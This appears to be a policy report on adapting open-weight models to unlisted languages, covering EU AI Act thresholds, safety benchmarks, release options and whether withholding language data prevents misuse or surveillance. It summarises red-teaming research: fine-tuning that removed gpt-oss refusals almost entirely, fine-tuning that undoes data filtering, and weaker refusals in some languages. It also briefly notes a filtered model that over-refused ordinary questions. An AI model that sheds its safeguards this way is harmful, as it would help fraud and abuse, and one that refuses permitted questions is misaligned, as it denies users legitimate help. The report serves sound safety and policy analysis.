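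### Judging the model by its behaviour

An alternative is to test how much the model has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out two ways to do this.

The first compares capability profiles. Testers score the original and modified models in four broad cognitive domains, then add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

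distance = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

Here a₁ to a₄ are the original model's scores and b₁ to b₄ are the modified model's. If the distance exceeds some limit, the modified model counts as new. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this method because it detects broad changes and depends less on the choice of test questions.

The second compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions, with a correction for chance:

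similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A similarity of 1 means that the two models always choose the same answer, and 0 means that they agree only as often as two unrelated models with the same accuracies would. Suppose the original model gets 40% of four-option questions right and the modified one gets 50%. By chance, both would be right on 20% of questions (0.4 × 0.5) and would choose the same wrong answer on another 10% (0.6 × 0.5 × ⅓), so they would agree on 30%. If they actually agree on 65%, the similarity is (0.65 − 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.3), or 0.5.

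Neither method includes a limit on how much a model can change before it counts as a different one. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave that limit to policymakers because no purely technical fact determines it.

For language adaptation, the result would depend almost entirely on the language of the tests. A regulator who tested the adapted Chichewa model in English would conclude that almost nothing had changed. Tests in Chichewa would reveal the difference, but most small languages have few good tests, if any, and commissioning them could cost more than the adaptation.

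Comparing individual answers can also mislead in a language the model handles badly. A model that is nearly guessing may change many of its answers after a little training without getting better at the test. Its similarity score would then be low, and the regulator might treat it as a new model even though it had learned almost nothing.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider indicators that are easier to measure, including compute, money and the amount of data. They conclude that linking these to changes in behaviour requires experiments, partly because some training methods are more efficient than others and partly because removing an ability is much easier than adding one. They propose applying one common method at a time, in different amounts, to several models and measuring how much each model's profile changes. If compute predicted the change, a regulator could then set a compute limit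 for that method.

The language experiments suggest that compute poorly predicts gains across methods and datasets. In Chichewa, low-rank LoRA took about two thirds as much compute as updating every weight but produced less than a third of the gain. In Portuguese, Llama 2 7B gained more from selected text than from unselected text, with a fifth of the compute. These results show that two runs with similar compute can have very different effects, though the experiments did not test the study's four domains.

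Compute still has the advantage that anyone can calculate it before training starts. A workable compromise would be to keep the compute threshold as a first filter and use behavioural tests only for modifications that regulators have a particular reason to worry about.

### Regulating the use

Someone who adapts a model but isn't covered by the AI Act's rules for models may still have duties because of how people use the result. The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and these rules don't depend on compute. Schnurr (2026) examines them in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, written for CERRE, a think tank on regulation whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

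In one of Schnurr's examples, a company builds a tool on top of a general-purpose system to rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose, even though it hasn't retrained anything. The same would apply to a company that used an adapted Estonian model to rank applicants in Estonia. These rules start to apply in December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act*, updated in October 2026.

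Adding a language to a high-risk system already in use could also trigger a new assessment. The act requires one after a "substantial modification", which includes an unplanned change that affects whether the system still meets the requirements. Schnurr gives the example of retraining on new data that changes accuracy for different groups of people. A hiring tool assessed in English and then extended to Māori could easily fit that description, however little compute the extension took.

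Schnurr notes that an organisation that heavily modifies a general-purpose model only for its internal processes should generally not acquire a provider's duties. This exemption does not apply if the process is essential to a service for others, if it affects people's rights, or if the model poses systemic risk. Schnurr finds these conditions vague because a back-office model can gradually become part of a service that customers rely on.

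Schnurr also suggests that regulators could periodically reassess the total effect of many small updates, which can together amount to a large one. The suggestion concerns high-risk systems, but small updates can also add up under the one-third rule for models. If one group trains an open model with 20% of its original compute and a second group adds another 20%, neither has passed a third, although together they have used 40%. No language project in the table comes close to such amounts, but several groups often modify an open model in turn, and the guidelines don't explain how to count their compute.

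## What should a developer assume when releasing a model's weights?

A developer should assume that others can make an open model useful in most languages that have a moderate amount of online text, even those it doesn't list as supported. It should also assume that the model's safeguards may be weaker in those languages, and that the people who adapt it may have no good way to check.

### What a list of supported languages does

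A list of supported languages is mainly the developer's assurance of the model's quality in those languages. It usually doesn't limit what users may do with the model, and it doesn't prevent further training.

In the model card for Llama 3.3, which appears in NVIDIA's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, Meta lists eight supported languages and puts "use in languages beyond those explicitly referenced as supported" out of scope. Meta adds in a note that it trained the model on more than those eight languages, and that developers may fine-tune it for others if they follow the licence and the acceptable use policy and take responsibility for the new languages. The licence, in Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, grants the right to "create derivative works of, and make modifications to" the model.

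Even a licence that banned other languages would be hard to enforce. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says the company can't see what people put into a downloaded model, or what comes out, unless they share it. A ban would probably deter universities and companies that publish under their own names, but not someone who planned to commit fraud.

Newer open models are similar. Meta trained Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from August 2026, on data in more than 100 languages but hasn't evaluated it in all of them, according to the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*. Meta asks developers to do their own safety testing for their "proposed languages". The model's Apache 2.0 licence allows modification and sets no conditions about language. *Jais 3* lists as out of scope any use that needs reliable performance in languages other than Arabic and English. Yet the release includes code and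 checkpoints, partly so that others can adapt the underlying K2 Horizon models to more languages.

A model that supports many languages doesn't necessarily perform equally well in all of them. Gemma 3 supports over 140 languages and Qwen3 supports 119, according to *Jais 3*. But on MMLU-ProX, a test of academic and professional subjects, the largest Gemma 3 scored 7.8 points lower in Arabic than in English, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 6.9 points lower. Llama 3.3, which doesn't list Arabic as a supported language, scored 14.7 points lower.

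A model's size can be a barrier to adding a language. Amazon's open model Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). The download page that hosts Amazon's *LICENSE.md* labels the model as English, though Amazon (2026) promotes open weights as a way for customers to "customize it with their own data". At 16 bytes per weight, updating the whole model would take 17.6 terabytes of memory, which is the memory of about 220 H100 chips. Few language projects could afford that, although LoRA would need much less memory.

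### Who could add an unlisted language?

For many languages, the text and skill needed to add them to a model are fairly easy to find. FineWeb2 supplies the text, and Zamir and colleagues have published the code and models from their work on Chichewa and Māori. A few engineers could cheaply repeat that work for another language with a similar amount of text, though they would need speakers to check the output.

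Most people with a reason to add a language want a useful model for its speakers. Someone who wants to cause harm often has less to gain. An attacker who wants technical help, such as with breaking into a computer network, can ask in English and translate the answer. A new language matters more for fraud, harassment and propaganda, because the victims read what the model writes. Adaptation can greatly improve translation into the new language, which would help a fraudster. But a fraudster could also use a commercial translator, or wait for a university to publish an adapted model. The risk that a release adds therefore depends on what people can already use.

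The assumption doesn't hold for every language. When almost no text exists, as with Kalamang, current methods produce only rough translations of simple sentences. But a developer can't recall published weights, and both the supply of text and the training methods will probably improve, so someone may be able to add a language two years after release that nobody could add at first.

Developers can get a first estimate by testing the unmodified model in languages they don't list as supported. A score like the 60% that the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 got on Chichewa reading strongly suggests that a small project could build a usable assistant.

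### Do safeguards survive adaptation?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and to avoid biased or toxic answers. Whether an adapted model has these safeguards depends partly on which weights the adaptation starts from.

Zamir and colleagues started from the pretrained version of Gemma 3, which had not been through Google's instruction tuning, and merged in Google's chat model only at the end. The table compares their Chichewa models with Google's on three English tests. Higher scores are better on BBQ, which tests for social bias, and ToxiGen, which tests for toxicity. Lower scores are better on RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how often a model continues a passage with toxic text.

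| Model | BBQ | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chat model, 4 billion parameters | 59.3 | 81.5 | 0.35 |
| Chichewa model before merging | 48.7 | 42.5 | 4.79 |
| Chichewa model after merging | 54.3 | 77.6 | 1.44 |
| Google's chat model, 12 billion parameters | 67.4 | 86.2 | 0.21 |
| Chichewa model before merging | 54.4 | 60.6 | 4.26 |
| Chichewa model after merging | 70.6 | 86.5 | 0.85 |

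The models did much worse before merging, and the Māori results were similar. The pretrained weights had never received Google's safety training, so the Chichewa text can't have erased it. Someone who builds a chat model from pretrained weights therefore has to supply the safeguards too.

Merging restored most of the scores, and the larger merged model slightly beat Google's on the first two tests. Toxic continuations remained rare but were about four times as common as in Google's models. Chichewa scores were highest with slightly less of Google's tuning than these merged models kept. A group that cared only about Chichewa might therefore keep less of that tuning, and nobody has measured how that would affect safety.

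These tests also measure safety narrowly. None of them checked whether the models refuse harmful requests, and all three were in English. ToxiGen usually asks a model to recognise hateful statements, so a model may score low because it judges text badly rather than because it writes hateful text. Zamir and colleagues think merging is unlikely to guarantee safety across languages. They warn that English tests can miss harmful requests that a model would answer in another language.

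*Jais 3* provides the best evidence on refusals in an adapted language. Its developers started from finished chat models and tested the six resulting models on 1,254 harmful prompts from AraSafe, a benchmark that native speakers wrote in standard Arabic and several dialects. The prompts cover eight kinds of harm, including terrorism, hate speech and privacy violations. The models refused between 92.1% and 93.5% of the prompts, so each model did not refuse 81 to 99 of them. The two earlier Jais 2 models, which their developers trained from scratch, refused 88% and 89%.

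An adapted model can therefore refuse harmful requests fairly consistently in its new language. But the Jais team published no AraSafe scores for the models it started from, so we can't tell whether adaptation strengthened or weakened their refusals. The team also left out AraSafe's harmless prompts, so a model that refused too readily would have lost no points. The Jais models had far more instruction examples than a small language is likely to have. The team cites a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues that found even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

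A model that refuses most harmful requests in one language may refuse far fewer in another. Fanar-2-27B, another Arabic-focused model, refused 94.5% of the AraSafe prompts but only 59% of the harmful English requests in the HarmBench benchmark. The largest dense Jais 3 model refused 93% on AraSafe and 97.5% on HarmBench. The two benchmarks contain different requests, so language may not explain all of Fanar's gap. Still, anyone who tested Fanar only in Arabic would have thought it much safer than it was.

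Communities also disagree about what a safe answer is. The Jais team ran a second test on sensitive topics in the Arab world, such as political repression and contested historical events. Judges assessed the controversial answers once from a government's perspective and once from the opposition's. Neutral or balanced answers counted as safe from both perspectives. Every model scored lower from the government's perspective, in one case by 21 points, while the Jais 3 models scored at least 96.9% on every part of the test. A model can earn a high score by avoiding politics, which some speakers would consider a fault. A developer who leaves safety tuning to the people who adapt the model also lets them decide what counts as safe.

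### Testing modified versions before release

A developer who tests only the version it plans to publish won't learn what others could turn it into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI addressed this before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, by training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

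Further training cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without harming its general abilities, so a developer can't rely on refusals to stop a determined attacker in any language. Wallace and colleagues then trained the model on cybersecurity exercises and, with access to a web browser, on biology material. Overall, it still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model which the company had rated below its "High" risk level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, the company's safety advisers concluded that the modified model did not reach that level either.

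The researchers also asked how much the release would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training. The researchers did not give the other open models this training, so the study may have overstated what gpt-oss added.

The *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) by METR, an independent evaluation group, was limited to suggesting changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not cover whether to release the weights. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR also notes that the study left out the case where a biology start-up heavily retrains the model and publishes the new weights for others to build on. Language projects often work this way. A university may do the expensive training and publish the result, so that later users need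 much less money and skill.

Wallace and colleagues did not test added languages. This probably matters little for biology and cybersecurity, because an attacker could use the model in English. It matters more for fraud and propaganda, and for ordinary users who depend on the model's safeguards in their own language.

Meta mentions neither a fine-tuned version nor an added language in its published account of its tests for Muse Glimmer. It compared the model with other open models on chemistry and biology, and found it no more capable than others of its size. Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's cybersecurity rating from the rating of Muse Spark, a stronger Meta model.

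A basic language test would be cheap by comparison. The developer could choose a few unlisted languages with different scripts and amounts of text, adapt the model to each using public data, and compare the original and adapted versions on writing ability, refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. The computing for a run like the Māori one would cost $440, less than a thousandth of the budget that OpenAI assumed for its attacker. Paying native speakers to write prompts and judge answers would cost more than the computing. If the developer plans to publish the pretrained weights as well as the chat version, it should test adaptations of both, because the pretrained weights may have few safeguards.

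### Comparing the release options

The case for open release is strongest for languages that commercial developers neglect. Fewer than 4% of people in Malawi speak English, according to Zamir and colleagues, so an assistant that works well only in English is of little use to most people there. Projects like the Chichewa one depend on open weights, which also let a public body run a model on its own computers. This helps if its records are confidential or its internet connection is poor. A compressed version of Muse Glimmer fits on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory and works offline.

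| Option | What a language group can do | What the developer still controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Train, merge, inspect and run the model | Almost nothing after the download | Mistakes are permanent |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train the model on the company's servers | Access, training data and monitoring | The group depends on the company |
| Staged release | Use a hosted or smaller model first, and the full weights later | The timing of each stage | The final stage is as permanent as any open release |
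| Safety data in more languages | Test and tune its own version | Nothing extra | People who mean harm can ignore it |

With hosted fine-tuning, a company lets customers train a model but keeps the weights on its own servers. Amazon's Nova Forge works roughly this way. According to eCommerceNews, customers can add their own data at several stages of training and run the result on Amazon's cloud, with safety tools included. A host can screen training data and cut off abusive customers, which nobody can do after an open release. But a company with no Chichewa speakers or reliable Chichewa filters would struggle to recognise abuse in Chichewa. The language group also has to give the company its text and could lose its model if the company ended the service.

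A staged release gives the developer time to learn from how people use the model, but this helps with languages it doesn't list as supported only if the developer studies requests in them and tests the model's refusals there. A related approach is to publish the weights of a weaker model and keep the strongest one hosted. Meta does this with what Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls a "two-tier" lineup. Meta judged in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* that its hosted model would probably reach "high risk" in chemistry and biology without safeguards. Releasing the weights of such a model would be hard to justify however many languages it supported.

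A developer can provide safety data alongside any of the other options. Zamir and colleagues call for separate datasets on harmful requests, bias and toxicity, some of it written by the communities themselves. They also suggest small "guard" models that screen requests and answers in one language or a few related ones. These datasets and models would mainly help well-meaning adapters, who often have no safety tests in their language and, under the EU's one-third rule, are rarely legally required to run any.

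For a model that passes a worst-case test in English, open release together with such data looks like the best choice. The remaining risk in unlisted languages comes largely from fraudsters, who have other tools, and from careless adaptation, which better data could reduce. Leaving a language off the list would reduce neither risk, and leaving its text out of training is a separate decision with its own drawbacks. Developers can also help by publishing both the pretrained and the chat versions of a model. Zamir and colleagues restored most of Gemma 3's safety scores by merging, which they could do only because Google had released both versions.

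## Does withholding language data protect anyone?

Withholding language data rarely stops an outsider from building a model of the language, because enough text is usually public already. It can work for a very small language with no machine translator, though probably not against a government that can collect its own data. Many communities that withhold data mainly want control over how others use it, and they can have good reasons for that even if they can't stop someone from building a model.

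People withhold data for different purposes. A community may want to prevent unwanted models of its language, or to make it harder for a government to monitor its speakers. A developer may leave a language out of a model's training to limit misuse in that language. The data and the likely adversary differ in each case, so success in one case is weak evidence that withholding will work in another.

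### What communities ask for

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has an archive of more than 30 years of recordings. It includes about 1,000 hours of Māori speech, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. Te Hiku builds its models only from material that people contributed with full consent, and the contributors keep ownership.

Te Hiku Media offers its tools under what it calls a kaitiakitanga licence, named after a Māori concept of guardianship, and describes itself as the guardian of the data people share. The terms differ between products. It promises to use recordings from its pronunciation app, Rongo, only in ways that fit Māori values and help to revitalise the language. It forbids users of its transcription tool, Kaituhi, from using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. The Spinoff reports that the licence also prohibits using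 the tools for discrimination or surveillance.

Te Hiku Media explains in the licence for its programming interface, Papa Reo, why it doesn't publish everything. It argues that colonisation has already held back Māori people's ability to develop and innovate, and that opening up its tools, data and knowledge would let others colonise Māori again digitally. *Teaching the machines to speak* (Harley, 2025) reports that Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told an Indigenous business forum in 2025 that people who don't control their own data will lose their language and identity.

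These arguments are part of a wider movement for Indigenous data sovereignty, which holds that Indigenous people should control data about their communities, lands and knowledge. The Spinoff reports that Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori network, has published principles on control, consent and stewardship based on six Māori values. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles, which apply similar ideas internationally. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

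Some newer African licences focus on sharing the benefits. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, from the University of Pretoria, gives users in developing countries easier terms than users elsewhere, who must give something back to the communities that supplied the data. The Esethu licence, first used for a collection of isiXhosa speech, has a similar aim.

Most of these statements are about who decides and who benefits. Only some, such as the ban on building models with Kaituhi, are meant to stop others from building something.

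### A test based on cost

Whether withholding prevents a model depends on how much it adds to an outsider's costs. Let C₁ be the cost of building a model of a given quality with the withheld data, C₂ the cost without it, and V what the model is worth to the outsider. Withholding changes the outcome only if

C₁ < V < C₂

If V is less than C₁, the outsider wouldn't have built the model anyway, and if V is more than C₂, the outsider builds it from other sources. Withholding a collection that is irreplaceable to a community can therefore offer little protection, because a much worse substitute may be good enough for the outsider.

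Public text, existing translators and text in related languages all reduce C₂. The ability to collect new data also reduces it, which is why a government is much harder to stop than a small company.

### Māori: the text is already public

Zamir and colleagues got their Māori pretraining text from FineWeb2, which anyone can download, and from a commercial translator. Renting chips for their largest model would cost about $440. Judging by the Chichewa experiments, an outsider could skip the translation and rewriting, which cost far more, and still get a useful model.

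Te Hiku's archive would add little to this by volume. At 150 words a minute, 1,000 hours of speech is about 9 million words, or 18 million tokens at two tokens per word. The web text in the Māori mixture came to 248 million tokens, almost 14 times as much. For a general text model, C₂ is therefore at most slightly higher than C₁.

Māori publishers can't take the web text back either. Existing copies of FineWeb2 would survive even if every Māori website blocked automated collection tomorrow.

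The archive looks harder to replace for speech recognition. But Meta aimed for only ten hours of speech per language, a hundredth of what Te Hiku has, and an outsider could pay speakers to record that much. A system trained on those recordings would probably be worse than Te Hiku's, especially with older speakers or regional accents, but it could still produce usable transcripts.

Withholding language data can prevent others from building models that reproduce its particular content. A model trained on web text and translated English pages may write passable Māori without being able to retell the stories that elders told on Te Hiku's recordings. Someone who wanted a model that could retell them would need the archive, or other people willing to tell the stories.

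The Kaituhi rule also bars outsiders from using the tool to turn other people's recordings into training text. Without the rule, a good transcription tool would lower their costs even if Te Hiku never released its own recordings. But the rule binds only people who use Kaituhi, and an outsider could use Meta's open speech recognition models instead.

### A small language with no translator

Withholding data has much more effect when a language has fewer than 5 million words of web text and no machine translator. An outsider then has too little text for continued pretraining. Without a translator, they also can't produce more text from English pages or get around the problem by translating requests into English and the answers back.

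The outsider would have to create the text, most likely by transcribing speech. Reaching 5 million words takes about 550 hours of recordings. If a speaker earns $15 an hour and needs ten hours to transcribe and check each hour of speech, recording and transcription would take about 6,000 hours of work and cost about $90,000. Renting the chips to train on the text would probably cost less than $100.

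If the community already has a transcribed archive of that size, withholding it raises an outsider's costs from under $100 to about $90,000. That would deter a hobbyist or a company that expected few customers. The outsider would also need speakers to do the work, which gives the community another chance to refuse.

Withholding data protects a language less when other material in it is already public. Many small languages have a Bible translation, which might run to 800,000 words, and linguists may have published a grammar and a dictionary. With such texts in the prompt, current models can roughly translate simple sentences, which may be enough for someone who only wants the gist of a message. Text in a large related language can also help, as Croatian did for Slovene.

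Speech can also be easy to collect in a language with little web text. Zamir and colleagues point out that Saraiki and Kituba have little text online although millions of people speak them. A government or telephone company could record 550 hours of such a language in a day. It would still have to pay for transcription, but $90,000 is a small sum for either.

### Can withholding make surveillance harder?

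Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) report in *The party's AI* that Chinese state institutions are developing language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean to monitor and control what people say in those languages. They wrote the report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, with funding from the Human Rights Foundation.

Their main example is a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing, which China's education ministry established in 2023. It develops models in all four languages, and its website lists monitoring public opinion online as a research priority. The laboratory aims to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that tracks topics, analyses sentiment and gives early warnings. *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an interview in Global Issues, describes such platforms as scanning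 Tibetan and Uyghur text, audio and video for dissent, religious activity and cultural advocacy.

There is stronger evidence of what these institutions intend than of what they have achieved. Ryan and colleagues quote the laboratory's description of its aims and report that the government is already testing some systems. But they call their evidence partial, because China restricts information, and give no figures for how well the language systems work.

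The laboratory says it collects text, pictures, emoticons and videos that people post online in China's minority regions and in countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. It has also formed a consortium of six regional universities to share language data. A community can do little about either source. Monitoring posts requires collecting them, and the collected posts are well suited to training the monitoring system. Speakers could keep that text from the state only by giving up writing online in their own language, which would largely achieve a censor's aim.

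Monitoring posts in a language requires less data than conversing in it. Gurgurov and colleagues' small models needed only about 700 labelled examples per language to sort sentences by topic. A government could pay a few speakers to label that many posts in a week. The resulting classifier might make many mistakes, but officials could still use it to choose which posts to read.

A well-connected institution can gather a large amount of Tibetan text. In *From Curated Data to Scalable Models*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe how their group at Tianjin University collected 72 GB of it to adapt the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They present the work as a way to make AI fairer and protect cultural diversity, and they mention no link to surveillance. But a monitoring project could use similar sources.

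| Source of Tibetan text (Yang and colleagues) | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Private archives | 41.1 GB | Mainly books and classical works |
| Machine translation | 17.5 GB | Web and synthetic text translated with Google Translate |
| Public datasets | 9.5 GB | Mostly web pages, with some news and books |
| New web collection | 4.2 GB | 204,125 pages from 55 websites |

Without the private archives, the group would still have had 31 GB. The public datasets and the new web pages alone come to almost 14 GB, or about 1.6 billion tokens at the corpus's average number of tokens per gigabyte. That is roughly 11 times the amount of Chichewa web text that was enough to improve Gemma 3, though the tokenizers differ. The training run used about 43 billion tokens, including Chinese and English, and renting the chips for it would cost about $3,700.

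Other groups could start from existing collections. *Tibetan Language and AI* (2025) lists one with more than 11 billion tokens, and *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) took 200,000 texts for continued pretraining from datasets that others had assembled.

Withholding Korean data can't protect the roughly 1.7 million ethnic Koreans in China, because South Korea produces an enormous amount of Korean text that they don't control. No country produces Uyghur text on that scale, but more than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey, and anything they publish is also available to the Chinese state.

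The state's motives also make it hard to deter. Ryan and colleagues explain that companies have little commercial reason to build models for such small groups, so the government pays for them. Its V is political, so a somewhat higher bill for text is unlikely to change its decision.

Keeping recordings private protects the people in them from misuse, with or without a language model. An oral-history interview can reveal names, family ties, religious practices and political views, and someone could use the voice to identify or imitate the speaker. Withholding recordings may also delay the monitoring of a dialect that people speak but seldom write. Both are good reasons to be careful with particular recordings, but they don't apply to a dictionary or a schoolbook.

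### Can a developer prevent misuse by leaving a language out?

Developers can make some dangerous knowledge harder to add to an open model by removing it from the original training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge.

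Two other papers measured how much fine-tuning a filtered model needs before it can predict text on the missing subject as well as an unfiltered model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) removed biology from English Wikipedia, and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medical pages from educational web text.

| Study | Subject removed | Model parameters | Fine-tuning tokens |
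|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biological threats | 6.9 billion | Resisted up to 305 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | 85 million to 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion | 0.1 million |

The choice of test probably explains much of this range. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned and tested their models on medical research articles. Even their unfiltered model had probably been trained on few of these, so the filtered model had a smaller gap to close. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of article that the test used. O'Brien and colleagues tested factual questions, which require more than familiarity with how biologists write. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues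 measured also depends on how the test was set up.

Developers may be able to strengthen the effect. Glarou and Jaggi added an occasional training step that made the model worse at predicting medical text, which raised the fine-tuning needed from 0.1 million tokens to 2.1 million. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering sets larger models back further. Removing medical documents left the largest model only about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute. Removing individual medical tokens instead left it about as good as one trained with 1/7,000 of the compute.

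Someone who has the removed data can largely undo a filter by fine-tuning the model on that data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that this almost fully restored filtered protein models, though larger models needed more compute.

The main obstacle may therefore be getting the data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 305 million tokens is not much fine-tuning, but they think good text on a dangerous subject may be hard to assemble. The dataset they used, along with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. Language data is usually easier to get, because ordinary writing is enough and FineWeb2 already supplies it sorted by language.

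A model also has less to learn when the withheld data is a language than when it is biology, where the model lacks the facts themselves. A model that has never seen Māori mainly lacks the words and grammar, because cross-lingual transfer lets it reuse much of what it learned in English.

A language is in one respect easier to remove from training data than a scientific subject, because software can recognise the language of a whole document fairly reliably. But it misses some short passages, and models can learn from them. Rathi and Radford note that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

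Shilov and colleagues tested this problem with Spanish. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, removed the Spanish stories, and then put some back to imitate a filter's mistakes. The model's Spanish improved quickly when the filter missed even a few stories. Another method, which confines Spanish to a small part of the network during training and then deletes that part, was less affected by such mistakes but made the model's English slightly worse. Their fine-tuning results are for biology, so they don't show how fast a model would relearn Spanish.

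BLOOM is a more realistic case. Its developers left Russian out, though not to prevent misuse, and Yong and colleagues later added it using 140 million tokens. By the usual rule, this extra training would cost less than $10 in chip rental today for the 3-billion-parameter version. The result was modest, but BLOOM was a weak model by current standards. The much more successful Estonian run on Llama 3.1, which had learned mostly from English, would cost about $4,800. If a withheld language has plenty of public text, an adversary could probably add it for a few thousand dollars at most.

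Leaving out a language with very little text could have a larger effect, because an adapter would struggle to make up for the missing training text. But the developer would have had little text to leave out, and anyone could still supply a dictionary and example sentences in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness in their filtered models, which could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt contained the relevant passage.

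Leaving a language out could also make safety training harder. Rathi and Radford tried to teach their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, while the model trained without individual medical tokens did much better. Nobody has run this test on a missing language, but most developers would remove a language by filtering out whole documents, the method that did worse in the medical test.

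### Consent, quality and bargaining power

A community can object to the use of its data even if a developer could have trained the model without it. Someone who told a family story to a local radio station didn't agree to let a foreign company train on it, even if other Māori text is available online. This is the strongest part of Te Hiku's position because it doesn't depend on how much text a model requires.

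Control over data also gives a community some control over quality. Shedlock told The Spinoff that knowledge changes its meaning when nobody in the community vouches for its accuracy. A community that supplies data under an agreement can ask to check the model's output, correct it and decide which subjects the model should avoid. It has no such rights over a model built from web pages.

Bargaining power, by contrast, depends partly on the cost test, because an outsider will pay no more for data than the savings or improvements it brings are worth. Te Hiku therefore has little to sell to someone who wants only a rough text model of Māori. It has much more to offer a company that wants accurate speech recognition, natural prose or the trust of Māori customers, because web text provides none of these. If a language has almost no public text, the community may control the only practical way to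 build a model, which would give it a strong bargaining position.

A licence can turn that position into money or services, but only if the community can find out who used its data. Small adaptation projects rarely have to disclose their training text. A community can reduce this problem by keeping the data on its own servers and offering a service instead of the data, as Te Hiku does with Papa Reo.

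### What withholding costs speakers

Zamir and colleagues note that models that handle a language badly already cost its speakers more to use, respond more slowly and may distort what they mean. As schools, clinics and courts start to use AI, people who can't use it in their own language may get worse services. Withholding data prolongs these problems if nobody else provides a good model.

Withholding data can also make the models people build worse. Outsiders who can't get good Māori text will train on whatever is left, including machine translations. If their models are then used to generate web pages in poor Māori, those pages may end up in the next training corpus. Learners, who are important to any language revival, would find it hard to tell the poor Māori from the good.

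The people who lose out when language data is withheld may not be the ones who decided to withhold it. An archive, a tribal authority or a group of elders may have good reasons to refuse to share data, while a young speaker who wants help with homework would rather they shared it. Communities that control their data collectively need some way to consider both views.

Te Hiku builds tools for Māori speakers itself, so withholding data from outsiders doesn't mean withholding the technology from the community. Few small communities have the engineers or the funding to do the same. The rest could keep personal and sacred recordings private and license everyday text to a university or company for a stated purpose, on condition that speakers can use the resulting model and check its quality.
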